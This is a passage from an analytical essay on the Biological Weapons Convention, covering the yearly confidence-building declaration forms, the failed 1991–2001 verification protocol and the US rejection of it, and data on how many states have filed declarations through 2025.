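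In a declaration on the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Soviet officials could have written "contaminated meat" under suspected source. But the form has separate lines for respiratory and intestinal symptoms, so they would have had to invent the clinical details too, and doctors abroad could have compared the entry with what émigrés and, later, the pathologists reported. A false return would have committed the government to a specific story, which is useful once other evidence turns up, though it wouldn't have exposed the leak. Officials could also have decided that the outbreak was normal and filed nothing.

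On Form C, states describe their publication policies in their own words, without a table or questionnaire. Members recommend that basic research in the life sciences generally be unclassified, and applied research too where commercial and national interests allow. A reader can learn from the form whether scientists are normally free to publish, but not what or how much research the state has classified.

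Form E covers legislation in a grid of 16 yes-or-no answers. The four rows cover the ban on weapons, exports of microbes and toxins, imports of them, and laboratory safety and security. For each, the state marks separately whether it has legislation, regulations and other measures, and whether it has amended any of them in the past year. Anyone offering legal help can use the answers to find countries with no law at all. The answers don't show the penalties or whether police and regulators enforce the rules, though members should be ready to supply copies of the texts if asked.

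On Form F, states declare whether they have run offensive or defensive programmes since 1 January 1946, when, and what the work involved, including production, testing, weaponisation, stockpiling and destruction. The start date excludes the Second World War, including Japan's use of biological weapons in China. The form requests locations, "if possible", for past defensive work but not for offensive work, so a government could admit to a past weapons programme without identifying any of its sites. It also has no line for the quantities a state made or destroyed.

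Finally, on Form G, states list the name and address of every public or private plant that makes vaccines they have licensed for people, along with the types of disease those vaccines cover. A state would list the vaccine plant with 80 unexplained days of fermentation without disclosing those days, because states do not report capacity, output or equipment. States also do not list plants that make only animal vaccines or products their own government hasn't licensed.

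No form covers the rest of industry. Factories that make antibiotics, enzymes, food ingredients and biological pesticides also use large fermenters, but governments have no duty to declare them. According to Iraq's cover story, Al Hakam was a feed plant with no level 4 laboratory, human vaccine line or defence work, so an official who believed the story could honestly have left it off every form. The 39 tonnes of growth media would also have gone unreported, because no form covers stocks of nutrients or microbes.

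### Whether states have to file, and who may read the returns

Returns are due on 15 April each year and cover the previous calendar year. The UN accepts late returns, and a state may submit an incomplete one and add the rest later.

Members disagree about whether they must file. The 1986 conference decided by consensus that states "are to implement" the measures "on the basis of mutual co-operation". In its guide, which has no formal status, UNODA interprets "are to implement" to mean that all members must participate. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, likewise told Parliament that two British declarations on past biological warfare work "were required" under the 1991 measures (Hansard, 1994). But Shearer and colleagues note that the returns are not legally binding, and that members at recent meetings have disagreed over whether a "politically binding" measure obliges them to file or only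 encourages them to. Later conferences have mostly urged and called upon states to take part, which is weaker wording than that of 1986.

The case for a legal duty to file looks weak, since no article of the Convention mentions declarations, as UNODA's guide acknowledges. But members agreed to the measures by consensus, so it seems fair to hold governments to them politically. Either way, a state that never files faces no penalty beyond a reminder.

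Each state also decides whether the public can read its return or only other members, who need a password. In 2001 Peter Hain, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that Britain had no agreement to make the contents of states' returns public, and that only a Review Conference could agree to do so. Since 2006 each state has been able to authorise the release of its own return. As of August 2025, states had restricted about 65 per cent of that year's returns. Shearer and colleagues found that in 2023 Belgium and the United States each submitted a public version and a restricted one, so outside readers cannot tell what the public versions leave out.

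Before 2006, the UN bound the returns together as they came, in a mixture of languages, and printed copies for the members' missions. The document typically ran to more than 1,000 pages. UN staff had no explicit authority even to ask for late returns. The Implementation Support Unit now sends reminders, helps governments fill in the forms and counts who has filed, but it has no mandate to analyse the answers or assess their validity, so it archives careless and careful returns alike. A state that doubts another's entry has to raise the matter itself, privately or through the consultations in Article V.

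Feakes goes further and says that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". Although several of the forms have "declaration" in their titles, a declaration in other arms treaties is usually a binding statement that inspectors can test. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports broad agreement that the returns contain too little detail for judging compliance, but it also describes a domestic benefit. To complete the forms, a government has to find out which relevant laboratories and programmes it has, and ministries that rarely talk to each other have to share information. A state that doesn't know what is happening on its own territory can hardly prevent banned work there, so this may be the returns' most dependable benefit.

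An electronic platform has made the returns easier to find. The Unit introduced it in August 2018 with money from Germany and the European Union, and states began filing through it in 2019. It replaced a password-protected website from 2007 and lets members search returns going back to 1987. In 2021, only 21 of the 92 states that filed used the platform. The Unit rebuilt it in March 2024 with British money and added optional machine translation, which is useful because the UN has no budget for translating returns. By mid-August 2025, only 30 of that year's 102 returns had come through the platform. Most governments still email a PDF. Differences in format and language are one reason the Unit can produce only basic statistics, and they make it laborious to compare one country's laboratories or spending with another's.

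### Reading a return from Australia

Australia files a declaration every year and publishes it. Its 2020 declaration, which covers 2019, is a useful case because few people suspect Australia of wanting biological weapons.

The first part of Form A covers the high-containment animal health laboratory at Geelong, which belongs to the national research agency, CSIRO. Among other things, its scientists study Hendra and Nipah, two bat-borne viruses that can kill people. The entry should state who runs and funds the laboratory, how large its level 4 units are and what kinds of microbe the staff handle. The second part covers biodefence research by the defence department's science organisation, including its staff, budget and published papers.

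Form G covers the vaccine manufacturer Seqirus, which has a plant in Melbourne. It makes a vaccine against Q fever, a bacterial disease that farmers and slaughterhouse workers catch from livestock. To make the vaccine, the company has to grow the bacterium and then kill it. The United States stockpiled the same bacterium as a weapon before Nixon ended the American programme.

A suspicious reader would learn from Form G only that a plant at a given address makes a vaccine against Q fever. To check further, the reader would need to know how much of the bacterium the company grew, how much went into vaccine and what happened to the rest. A comparison of this kind discredited Iraq's account of its growth media, but Form G gives none of the figures needed to make it. The declaration lists the defence scientists' papers but does not show what they chose not to publish. It also omits the stocks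 in Geelong's freezers, and Australia has no duty to describe the level 3 laboratories in its universities and hospitals.

None of this makes a hidden Australian programme likely. Journalists, members of parliament, drug regulators and foreign scientists can all look into these places independently of the Convention, and people trust Australia's return largely because they trust those checks. If a closed government sent in identical answers, readers would have much less reason to believe them. The forms therefore add the least confidence in closed countries, where other states most want it.

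### Russia's declaration of 1992

In 1992 Russia admitted on Form F that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, which it dated from 1946 to March 1992. The Convention had been in force for the last 17 of those years, so Russia was admitting to a breach. This is the most important disclosure any state has made on the forms.

But the form did not uncover the programme, which Pasechnik had exposed more than two years earlier. A government still hiding its programme would have answered "no", as the Soviet Union surely would have if the question had existed in 1987. Form F gave a new government that wanted to break with the past an official way to do so. That has some value, since a declaration sent to every member is harder to disown than a remark to an American president.

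British and American officials considered the declaration incomplete, but they had no procedure under the Convention for demanding a better one. Some Russian officials later went back on it and again described the Soviet work as defensive. The United States complained for years that Russia's subsequent returns did not show whether it had destroyed the programme or converted it to peaceful use. The forms don't oblige Russia to show this. Form F has a line for a summary of any destruction programme, but states are not asked for evidence, and in later years they can tick "nothing new to declare".

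In a statement at the August 2025 session, Russia's delegate said the country had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987 and had volunteered more information than the forms required. The statement did not mention the Soviet programme. The delegate also complained that other states were not reporting their military biological work abroad, and proposed a new form for it.

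## The verification protocol and its collapse, 1991 to 2001

When members expanded the yearly declarations in 1991, many also wanted a way to check one another's compliance. Over the next ten years they studied how to do this and then negotiated a protocol, an additional treaty that would have given the Convention inspectors. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks ended. Most of the participating governments had just said they could work from that draft, but Russia, China and Iran had spent years demanding changes that Western governments would not accept. People still disagree about whether the United States blocked a workable agreement or abandoned one that was already failing.

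### What the VEREX experts found

Some governments wanted to start negotiating at the 1991 Review Conference. According to Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, the United States blocked them because it considered verification extraordinarily difficult, and impossible for an international body. Kenneth Ward, later deputy head of the American delegation to the protocol talks, is a hostile but well-informed witness. As a compromise, the conference set up a group of government experts, usually called VEREX, to "identify and examine potential verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint". VEREX had no mandate to negotiate. A later body, the Ad Hoc Group, negotiated the protocol that the United States rejected, though some papers on AI governance credit it to VEREX.

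VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Twelve were off-site measures, which didn't require entering a laboratory or factory. They included reading scientific publications and national laws, collecting data on exports and production, comparing declarations, photographing sites from satellites and aircraft, and taking samples outside the fence. The other nine were on-site measures. Inspectors could interview staff, look around, identify key equipment, audit records, take samples and examine workers medically, since blood can show exposure to a microbe or vaccination against it. They could also leave instruments or people at a site to watch it continuously. The on-site measures also included exchange visits between scientists.

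The experts judged each measure by six criteria: the amount and quality of information it would provide; whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work; whether it could resolve doubts about compliance; the staff and equipment it would need; its financial, legal and safety implications; and how much it would disrupt research and industry or expose trade secrets.

In September 1993 VEREX reported that no single measure could verify compliance on its own. The vaccine plant with 80 unexplained days of fermentation shows why. A satellite photograph shows that the building exists, and a swab may find a dangerous microbe that the plant has good reason to hold. The logs might be more useful, but the managers write them. VEREX found that measures worked better in combination, for example when inspectors had declarations, information from other governments, satellite pictures and access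 to the site. It concluded that some measures would strengthen the Convention and could increase confidence "to varying degrees". Ward calls these results vague and inconclusive, and the experts did not design a verification system. Their finding on combinations was sound, though. In Iraq, for example, inspectors soon exposed the cover story by comparing foreign sales records with what they saw on the ground.

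### Six years of negotiation

American policy changed after President Bill Clinton took office in 1993. His administration also doubted that anyone could fully verify compliance with the Convention, but it concluded that more openness could deter cheating. In September 1994 a special conference of the members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. The Group's mandate covered compliance measures, confidence-building measures, definitions of terms, and cooperation in peaceful biology under Article X. Ward says that Russia insisted on the definitions and that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries, insisted on Article X. Because the Group worked by consensus, either could later delay the other measures until it was satisfied.

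The BWC Ad Hoc Group held 24 sessions in Geneva between 1995 and 2001. Its *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) lists 51 members at a three-week session in March 1997, including Iraq, whose biological programme UN inspectors were still investigating. Delegates put square brackets around any words they disputed. By that session they had agreed that states should declare something about biodefence each year, but the words "national" and "biological" were still in brackets. A complete bracketed draft, the "rolling text", followed that summer, and by 2001 it ran to 343 pages.

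In 1995 Russia proposed defining more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the Convention because it did not know what the words meant. Russia later proposed threshold quantities for dangerous microbes, and a laboratory that held less than the threshold would count as compliant. This would have replaced the general purpose criterion, which is at the core of the treaty, with a quantity limit. Such a limit is a poor test of compliance because microbes multiply.

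Russia also tried to restrict investigations. At first it wanted only the Security Council, where it has a veto, to authorise them. A later proposal would have barred evidence from defectors, which had been the most important evidence in the Soviet case. Russia opposed any investigation of suspicious disease outbreaks, and when the Americans mentioned Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation again blamed contaminated meat, although Yeltsin had admitted the truth in 1992. Ward infers that Russia was protecting a continuing weapons programme. The proposals are consistent with that, but also with a defence ministry that simply wanted to keep foreigners out of its laboratories, as it had already done with British and American visitors.

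Iran, China, India and Pakistan concentrated on trade. Western and some other states coordinate their export controls on dual-use biological and chemical goods through an informal body called the Australia Group, which Iran and its partners regarded as discrimination that Article X forbade. They wanted states to grant an export licence whenever the buyer's government promised peaceful use, a panel of experts to rule on refusals, and existing groups such as the Australia Group to disband. Western governments objected that a supplier would have to reveal its intelligence to the panel to justify a refusal. This is a strong objection, because a buyer who saw the evidence could often work out who had supplied it. The complaint behind the proposal was also real, since a developing country that was refused a fermenter had nowhere to appeal.

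Western governments also disagreed with one another. The European Union wanted a system like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with broad declarations, random inspections to check them and a large organisation. One faction in Washington agreed, while another wanted few declarations and a small organisation, but strong powers to investigate suspect sites. The American position moved slowly from the smaller plan toward a mixture of the two. Washington eventually accepted random visits, but only to increase transparency, not to confirm that declarations were accurate.

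### The composite text

Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian ambassador who chaired the Group, began private consultations on the remaining issues in July 2000. In February 2001 South Africa and the European Union asked him for a complete draft. On 30 March he produced the composite text, which ran to 210 pages, had no brackets, and offered a compromise on every open question. Brugger summarises it for the Washington-based Arms Control Association in *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), three British academics who supported the protocol, go through it article by article in *The Composite Protocol Text*.

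Within 180 days of joining, a state would have declared any offensive programme it had run since 1946 and any defensive work of the previous ten years. Then, by 30 April each year, it would have declared its current biodefence programme and the following types of site:

- all maximum-containment laboratories
- high-containment laboratories larger than 100 square metres, if they made vaccines or certain other products, or genetically modified a listed microbe or toxin
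- containment facilities of more than 100 square metres for plant diseases
- sites that worked with listed microbes or toxins in particular ways, such as turning them into aerosols
- vaccine plants and some other factories that grow microbes

These rules would have covered much that the voluntary forms omit, including many level 3 laboratories. States would also have reported the amounts of listed microbes and toxins held at declared biodefence sites, although only in ranges such as 10 to 50 grams. The list applied only to declarations, including who had to make them, so the general purpose criterion would still have defined what the Convention banned. But a state with a large defence programme could have left out its smaller sites.

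The protocol would have legally required states to file declarations. A state whose yearly declaration was six months late would have lost access to other states' declarations, and the organisation's council could have imposed further penalties, such as loss of the state's vote. States that ignore the confidence-building measures face no comparable penalties.

An Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, with about 250 staff, would have run the system from The Hague or Geneva. An Executive Council of 51 elected member states would have decided by vote, without any veto. The staff could have made at most 120 visits a year worldwide, including 60 to 90 random "transparency visits" to declared sites. No state would have received more than seven of these a year, but every state with declared sites would have received at least two in five years. Factories that made antibiotics and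 similar products would have been exempt until members reviewed the protocol, within five years of its entry into force.

The drafters kept these visits unintrusive. The organisation would have had to give 14 days' notice and send no more than four people. The hosts would have operated the cameras and decided what the visitors could see, so the visitors could have helped an honest state correct its declaration but would have had trouble catching a dishonest one.

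### One suspicious plant, step by step

Suppose the vaccine plant with 80 unexplained days had belonged to a state that had joined the protocol. Its government would have declared it by 30 April. A transparency team might have visited, but sites would have been chosen at random, so the plant might have gone years without a visit. If a team had come, the managers could have shown it the production hall and withheld the logs.

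Now suppose that another government learned of the missing days and asked for an explanation. The plant's government would have had 20 days to reply in writing. If the reply was unconvincing, the two sides would have met. If the meeting also failed, the organisation's director-general could have suggested that the host offer a clarification visit. The host would have had 21 days to offer one. After that, the Executive Council could have voted to send a team anyway, with seven days' notice. The fixed periods add up to

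20 + 21 + 7 = 48 days,

and the meeting and the vote would have taken more time. The team would then have worked under the same restrictions as a transparency visit.

The suspicious government could also have asked for a full investigation, after consulting the host if possible. The director-general would have checked that the request contained the required details, such as roughly when and where the banned work had happened. A facility investigation would then have needed a simple majority of the council. The drafters set different voting thresholds for different cases. The last column assumes that all 51 members vote.

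| What a state asks to have investigated | Rule | Votes that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A particular facility | Goes ahead only if a simple majority approves | 26 in favour |
| Alleged use of biological weapons on its own territory | Goes ahead unless three quarters vote to stop it | 39 to stop it |
| Alleged use on another member's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it | 26 to stop it |
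| A suspicious outbreak on its own territory | Goes ahead unless two thirds vote to stop it | 34 to stop it |
| A suspicious outbreak on another member's territory | Goes ahead only if a simple majority approves | 26 in favour |

An accuser who wanted to investigate an outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk would therefore have needed 26 votes. Getting them against a superpower might have been hard, but it was possible, whereas the Soviet Union could have vetoed a complaint in the Security Council.

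If the council approved an investigation of the vaccine plant, the host would have received at least 12 hours' notice before the team landed, and would have had to give access within 108 hours of that notice. Up to 25 investigators could then have worked for 84 hours. They would have had to start with the least intrusive methods, and the host could have covered equipment, refused samples and made the final decision on access. If the host withheld something, it would have been expected to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way.

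Four and a half days is long enough to empty and sterilise a fermenter, so the team would probably not have caught anyone in the act. Faking the paperwork would have been harder. Logs, staff rosters, quality tests and orders for growth media would have had to agree with a false account of the 80 days, and foreign suppliers might have held copies of the invoices. If the host had refused to produce any of these records, the team would have reported the refusal. The council and the yearly conference of members could then have suspended the state's rights, recommended joint action against it, or referred the matter to the UN, including the Security Council.

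### What trial visits found

Several governments tested visits to sites on their own territory. Canada and the Netherlands ran a joint trial at a large vaccine plant while VEREX was meeting, and Britain held practice inspections in the same period. Most of the trials were encouraging. Governments reported that a small team could reasonably judge whether a site was doing what it claimed, especially if it could talk to staff and look at records. They also reported that managers could protect commercial secrets by agreeing in advance what the visitors would see.

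The trials were a good test of how much a visit would disturb a plant, but they tested detection poorly because the hosts had volunteered and none was hiding a weapons programme. The visits to Biopreparat are better evidence on detection, and the visitors left with strong suspicions but no proof.

The American drug industry's main trade association accepted investigations of suspect sites but opposed random visits. Others in the industry were more open to inspection. Groups of industry experts disputed the view that monitoring must compromise trade or defence secrets. Later, three years after the United States had rejected the protocol, the Washington research institute CSIS (2004) brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections.

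### The American rejection and the replies

On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the composite text "even with changes" (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*).

Mahley argued that the text would catch almost nobody. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that could matter to the Convention, and their number and locations kept changing. States would declare only some of them, and visitors would see only some of the declared ones, which Mahley called "twice-removed randomness". If the country had 10,000 relevant sites, the maximum of seven random visits a year would cover about one in 1,400. Most visits would also go to open countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be cheating. He said chemistry was different because the ingredients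 of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants. In 2010 he described the Chemical Weapons Convention as an "albatross around the neck" of the protocol negotiations (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

On biodefence, he objected that the United States had the largest programme of any state at the talks and so had the most to lose. He argued that the declarations could reveal sensitive work, while the exemptions would let a cheating state hide a lot in sites it did not have to declare. On commercial secrets, he said that a visitor could work out a company's market from its production capacity, or its methods from the layout of its plant. But a company that used its right to cover things up might look guilty.

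Mahley also attacked the demands on trade. He said the Convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty" and that the United States would never give up its export controls. His objection applied mostly to other delegations' demands, because Tóth had left out the licensing panel and the ban on groups like the Australia Group. Tóth had asked states only to report on their controls and on exports of certain equipment, and to consult one another about doubtful transfers.

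The American case against the visits was consistent, although critics often say it contradicted itself by presenting them as both useless and dangerous. Visits could expose some of an honest drug company's secrets and still fail to catch a weapons maker, which would have two weeks to clean up. But the United States had helped to weaken the visits it called useless. It had opposed using random visits to confirm declarations, and Mahley acknowledged that the biodefence provisions contained a number of elements that his own government had demanded.

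Supporters answered the point about detection by saying that random visits were meant to keep declarations accurate, while investigations would deal with suspected cheating. A government considering a secret programme would have to file false declarations, prepare for visits and worry that a defector or a foreign intelligence service would provide grounds for an investigation. This would not guarantee discovery, but it would make cheating riskier and harder. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), Pearson, Dando and Sims described the protocol as part of a "web of deterrence", along with export controls, defences and the threat of a strong response, none of them sufficient alone. I think this is the better way to judge an arms treaty, but supporters could not show how large the deterrent effect would be, and Mahley thought it close to nothing.

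Pearson and colleagues also disputed that the objections were as long-standing as Mahley claimed. The United States had submitted about 16 of more than 450 working papers, against 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa, and they found little in the American papers to suggest that the government rejected the whole approach. In 1999, NATO leaders, including Clinton, had called for a legally binding protocol with "effective verification measures". The paper count is weak evidence, though, because a government that dislikes a negotiation may write less.

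Some Americans wanted to complete the protocol. James Leonard, a former ambassador to the Geneva disarmament talks, told a congressional hearing two weeks before Mahley's speech that the protocol was clearly imperfect but that completing it would improve American security, according to the official summary published with Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

Pearson and colleagues record that in the days before the American speech, statements on behalf of more than 50 of about 55 participating states had backed the text as the basis for a final agreement. The European Union was the largest group among them. After the speech, most governments saw no point in continuing without the United States. Whitehair and Brugger write in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that delegates then tried to produce a report but could not agree on whether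 to blame the Americans, even indirectly. The session ended on 17 August without one.

### Secret projects and the Review Conference

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed several secret American biodefence projects. In Project Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, the Central Intelligence Agency had the Battelle Memorial Institute, a private contractor, build and test copies of a Soviet bomblet to learn how well it would spread germs. In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered to defeat a vaccine. A third project, Bacchus, was the small production plant, made from commercial parts, that the United States had left out of its yearly declarations.

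The official claim that such work was defensive was hardest to justify for Clear Vision. Article I allows members to hold microbes for protective purposes, but its clause on weapons and means of delivery has no such exception and bans any designed for hostile purposes. The US government argued that a copy built for testing had no hostile purpose, though some lawyers disagreed. American officials would surely have rejected the same argument from Iran if it had been caught with these bomblets.

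The disclosure gave other governments a reason to suspect that the United States had rejected the protocol to protect these projects. The timing fits that suspicion, and Mahley had named biodefence as a concern. But the projects had run under Clinton, whose administration was still negotiating, so they cannot explain the decision on their own. It also isn't clear that the protocol would have revealed them. The United States would have had to summarise its biodefence research, testing and production each year, arguably including Clear Vision, but a contractor's laboratory might not have needed its own site declaration.

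The Fifth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 19 November, after letters containing anthrax spores had killed four people in the United States. A fifth died two days later. In his opening speech, John Bolton, an American under secretary of state, accused Iraq and North Korea of breaking the Convention and named other states he suspected. The delegates still came close to agreeing on a final declaration. On the last day, 7 December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and replacing the Group with yearly meetings. Its European allies had received no warning and were furious. The conference also decided by consensus, so the American proposal could not pass, and no final declaration could pass without the Americans. Tóth, who was presiding, suspended the conference for a year to keep it from failing outright. When members returned in November 2002, they agreed to hold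 yearly meetings on subjects such as national laws and laboratory security, with no negotiations on verification.

### Why the protocol failed

The United States said it rejected the protocol because the text was weak, and that explanation is partly right. Biology has far more relevant sites than chemistry, and the visits were unlikely to find a hidden programme. But a government that wanted a better text could have proposed one. One faction in Washington had favoured a smaller plan, with few declarations and strong investigations, which would have met much of Mahley's criticism. The United States didn't propose it in 2001, and Mahley told the other delegations that no amount of redrafting would help.

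Wasil and colleagues, writing about lessons for AI, attribute the rejection to concerns about proprietary information. That was one of Mahley's reasons, and drug companies did lobby against random visits. But these concerns seem unlikely to have been decisive, because Tóth had already exempted many drug factories from random visits for the first few years, and American chemical companies, which also have secrets, had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspections.

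Ward blames the other delegations. On 4 May 2001 a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran said wide differences remained and called for a return to the rolling text. Russia still wanted its definitions, and Russia and China both wanted the provisions on suspicious outbreaks removed. Iran said there would be no protocol until members settled the question of transfers. Ward concludes that the talks had already reached an impasse and that the United States merely provided a scapegoat. Jenni Rissanen, who followed the talks in Geneva, gave a different impression at the time, reporting in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001) that the session ended on 11 May with applause. An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that by late July the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol.

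These accounts can be reconciled, because governments can support a text as a basis for agreement and still intend to extract concessions. Ward notes that chairmen's texts had survived such bargaining in the negotiations on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, but he thought the dissatisfaction was much greater this time. Perhaps it was, but nobody found out how far Russia, China and Iran would have given way, because the American refusal meant they never had to decide.

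The new administration's policy best explains why the refusal was total. George W. Bush took office in January 2001, and officials reviewing the protocol that spring listed 37 problems with it. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council, replied that Clinton's administration would have embraced the protocol. Neither claim can be tested, and both speakers had a record to defend. The Clinton administration was divided and might well have pressed for more changes had it continued, but it had stayed in the negotiation for six years. The Bush administration left within six months and then tried to abolish the Group. It was also turning against several other international agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile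 Treaty.

Because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, one government's refusal ended the negotiation. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) argues that without the consensus rule the Group could have continued, as a number of delegations wanted. That is true, but the rule didn't prevent supporters from continuing elsewhere. When India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in Geneva in 1996, other states took the text to the UN General Assembly and adopted it there. The composite text of the protocol needed only 65 ratifications to enter into force, and the United States did not have to be among them. Supporters chose not to try, probably because a protocol without the country with the largest biodefence programme and a huge biotechnology industry would have left out much of what they wanted to see. Russia and China might have stayed out too.

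Nobody has formally ended the Ad Hoc Group, and its 1994 mandate remains in force. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) treats the new talks on strengthening the Convention as without prejudice to that mandate.

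## How many states declare, how well, and who reads the declarations, 2002 to 2026

After the protocol collapsed, the yearly declarations were the members' only regular way of reassuring one another. In 2003 only 35 states submitted one, the fewest since 1990. The number has since tripled, to a record 113 in 2024, and the Implementation Support Unit's training for officials is probably the main reason for the recent increase. But about two in five members still submit nothing, and most of those that do submit declarations don't make them public. Few officials who prepare declarations read other states' declarations regularly.

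### How many states file

The BWC Implementation Support Unit has published totals for every year from 1987 to 2021. CBW Events, whose author reports on the Convention's meetings, gives the totals for 2023 and 2024. The table shows selected years, with rounded membership figures for the earliest three.

| Year | Returns | Members | Share of members filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | about 110 | 15% |
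| 1996 | 52 | about 140 | 37% |
| 2003 | 35 | about 150 | 23% |
| 2006 | 58 | 155 | 37% |
| 2011 | 69 | 165 | 42% |
| 2016 | 83 | 178 | 47% |
| 2021 | 92 | 183 | 50% |
| 2023 | 106 | 185 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60% |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 | 189 | 57% |

Filing fell during the protocol negotiations, perhaps because governments expected binding declarations to replace the voluntary ones, and it stayed low for two years after the talks collapsed. It then rose, with a peak in 2016, when a Review Conference drew attention to the subject, and a dip in 2017. The first year in which half the members filed was 2021, 34 years after the exchange began. The BWC Implementation Support Unit expected the final total for 2025 to exceed the 2024 record.

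In these totals, a state that describes thirty laboratories counts the same as one that ticks "nothing new to declare" on every line. Since 2012 members have encouraged newcomers to send in one or two forms and add the rest in later years, an approach Japan has promoted. This is a sensible way to get a ministry started, but it means part of the recent rise consists of incomplete returns.

The Unit's list of the states that filed in 2021 also allows a breakdown by region. Here Cyprus counts as European, and Turkey and the Caucasus count as Asian.

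| Region | Members in 2021 | Filed in 2021 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45 | 37 | 82% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 58 | 30 | 52% |
| The Americas | 34 | 14 | 41% |
| Africa | 46 | 11 | 24% |

States with larger and wealthier civil services are generally more likely to file. None of the Pacific island states filed in 2021, and few people would suspect them of making weapons. But some absences matter. Indonesia, which exports vaccines, had filed four returns in 35 years. North Korea, which the United States has repeatedly accused of having a biological weapons programme, had filed just one, in 1990.

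Other states file in some years and not in others. Iran filed only once between 2012 and 2020 but has filed regularly since 2021. By September 2025, 12 of the 19 members in the Middle East and North Africa had filed for that year.

Feakes, the Unit's head, gave members further figures in August 2025 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). The number of members that had never filed a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by mid-August 2025. Nine states had filed for the first time that year, compared with one in 2020, and 67 had met the April deadline, up from 39 in 2020.

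In September 2025, 81 of the 189 members had not yet filed for the year, but most of them had filed before. At most 35 had never filed, so at least 46 had either stopped or were running late. Only 63 members had filed in every year from 2020 to 2025. Getting governments to file a first return is therefore only part of the problem, because many file once or twice and then lapse.

### Why states stay away, and what brought more of them in

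States that don't file rarely explain why. The Unit has twice told members that it has received little information about the reasons, so most explanations come from governments that file or have at least attended a training course.

*Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that at the August 2025 session Bhutan's delegate said the main obstacle to declaring was a lack of resources, not of political will, and that other delegations agreed. This is plausible for most of the states that do not declare. One foreign ministry official may have to find out which hospitals, universities, army units and companies do relevant work, then persuade them to answer questions. Feakes said that many of these officials have no legal authority to demand the information. The same few people often also handle reports on much the same subject for other bodies, such as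 the World Health Organization and the Security Council's committee on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

Late in 2024 the Unit polled national contact points, the officials responsible for the returns, at a workshop it held for them in Geneva. About 60 people answered, and 42% of them had done the job for one or two years. A third needed more than two weeks to prepare a return, and about half said they needed guidance or significant help. A country can easily stop submitting returns when the one person who knows the forms moves to another post.

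Language may also play a part, though poverty and small ministries probably matter more. Governments can file in any of the UN's six official languages, which do not include Portuguese. Among countries where Portuguese is an official language, Angola, Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe and Timor-Leste had never filed by 2021, and Mozambique had just filed for the first time. But many of the French-speaking and English-speaking countries nearby hadn't filed either.

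Governments also have little to gain from submitting a return, since other states are unlikely to react to it. Some of the officials and experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed described a vicious circle in which states stayed out of the exchange because they saw little value in it when so many others stayed out. A legal duty to submit returns might break the circle, and several delegations asked for one in August 2025, but it would not make the work any easier for governments that now find it too hard.

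The Unit has concentrated on making declarations easier to prepare. Between 2022 and August 2025 it ran 55 training events, at members' request, for 1,888 people from 145 member states. Officials from 22 states explained how they prepare their declarations. Britain, Cuba and the United States offer direct help, and the Unit provides an online course, a written guide and comments on drafts.

The timing suggests that the training worked. The number of returns rose by 28 between 2020 and 2024, from 85 to 113, and the number of members that had never filed fell by 27 between 2020 and August 2025. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from newcomers, the group the training was meant for. However, the Unit trained only governments that asked, and a government that asks for help is already more likely to file. The electronic platform is a weaker explanation, since most states still send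 their returns by email. The Unit doesn't explain the first part of the recovery, because the number of returns rose from 35 in 2003 to 58 in 2006, before the Unit opened.

Shearer and colleagues calculated how often states keep filing after their first declaration. Of the 128 states that first filed in 2020 or earlier, 88 filed in at least half of the following years up to 2023. Excluding states that have filed consistently since the first five years, the figure is 54 of 90, or 60%. They argue that making the first declaration easier would have lasting benefits. It probably would, but states that started on their own initiative may have been more willing than those that need persuading now, so new filers might drop out more often.

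The training depends largely on voluntary contributions from a few governments and the European Union, and Feakes warned that the recent progress could reverse if those contributions stopped.

### How good the returns are

Nobody has measured how accurate the returns are, because that would require comparing them with the laboratories they describe. The best available evidence is the opinions of informed people, and the most thorough collection of these is the study by Shearer and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

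The team invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries. Between May 2023 and January 2024 it held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. Of these people, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The team promised not to attribute their remarks. It then sorted the transcripts under 73 topics, focused mainly on those raised in at least ten interviews, and looked for differences between delegates and independent experts.

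The sample is weighted heavily toward committed members. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that filed regularly and 12 were with rich countries. About half the invitations to delegations went unanswered. The study is therefore a good guide to what active members think is wrong with the declarations, but a poor one to why other members stay away. Some officials may also have been guarded when speaking to an American institute.

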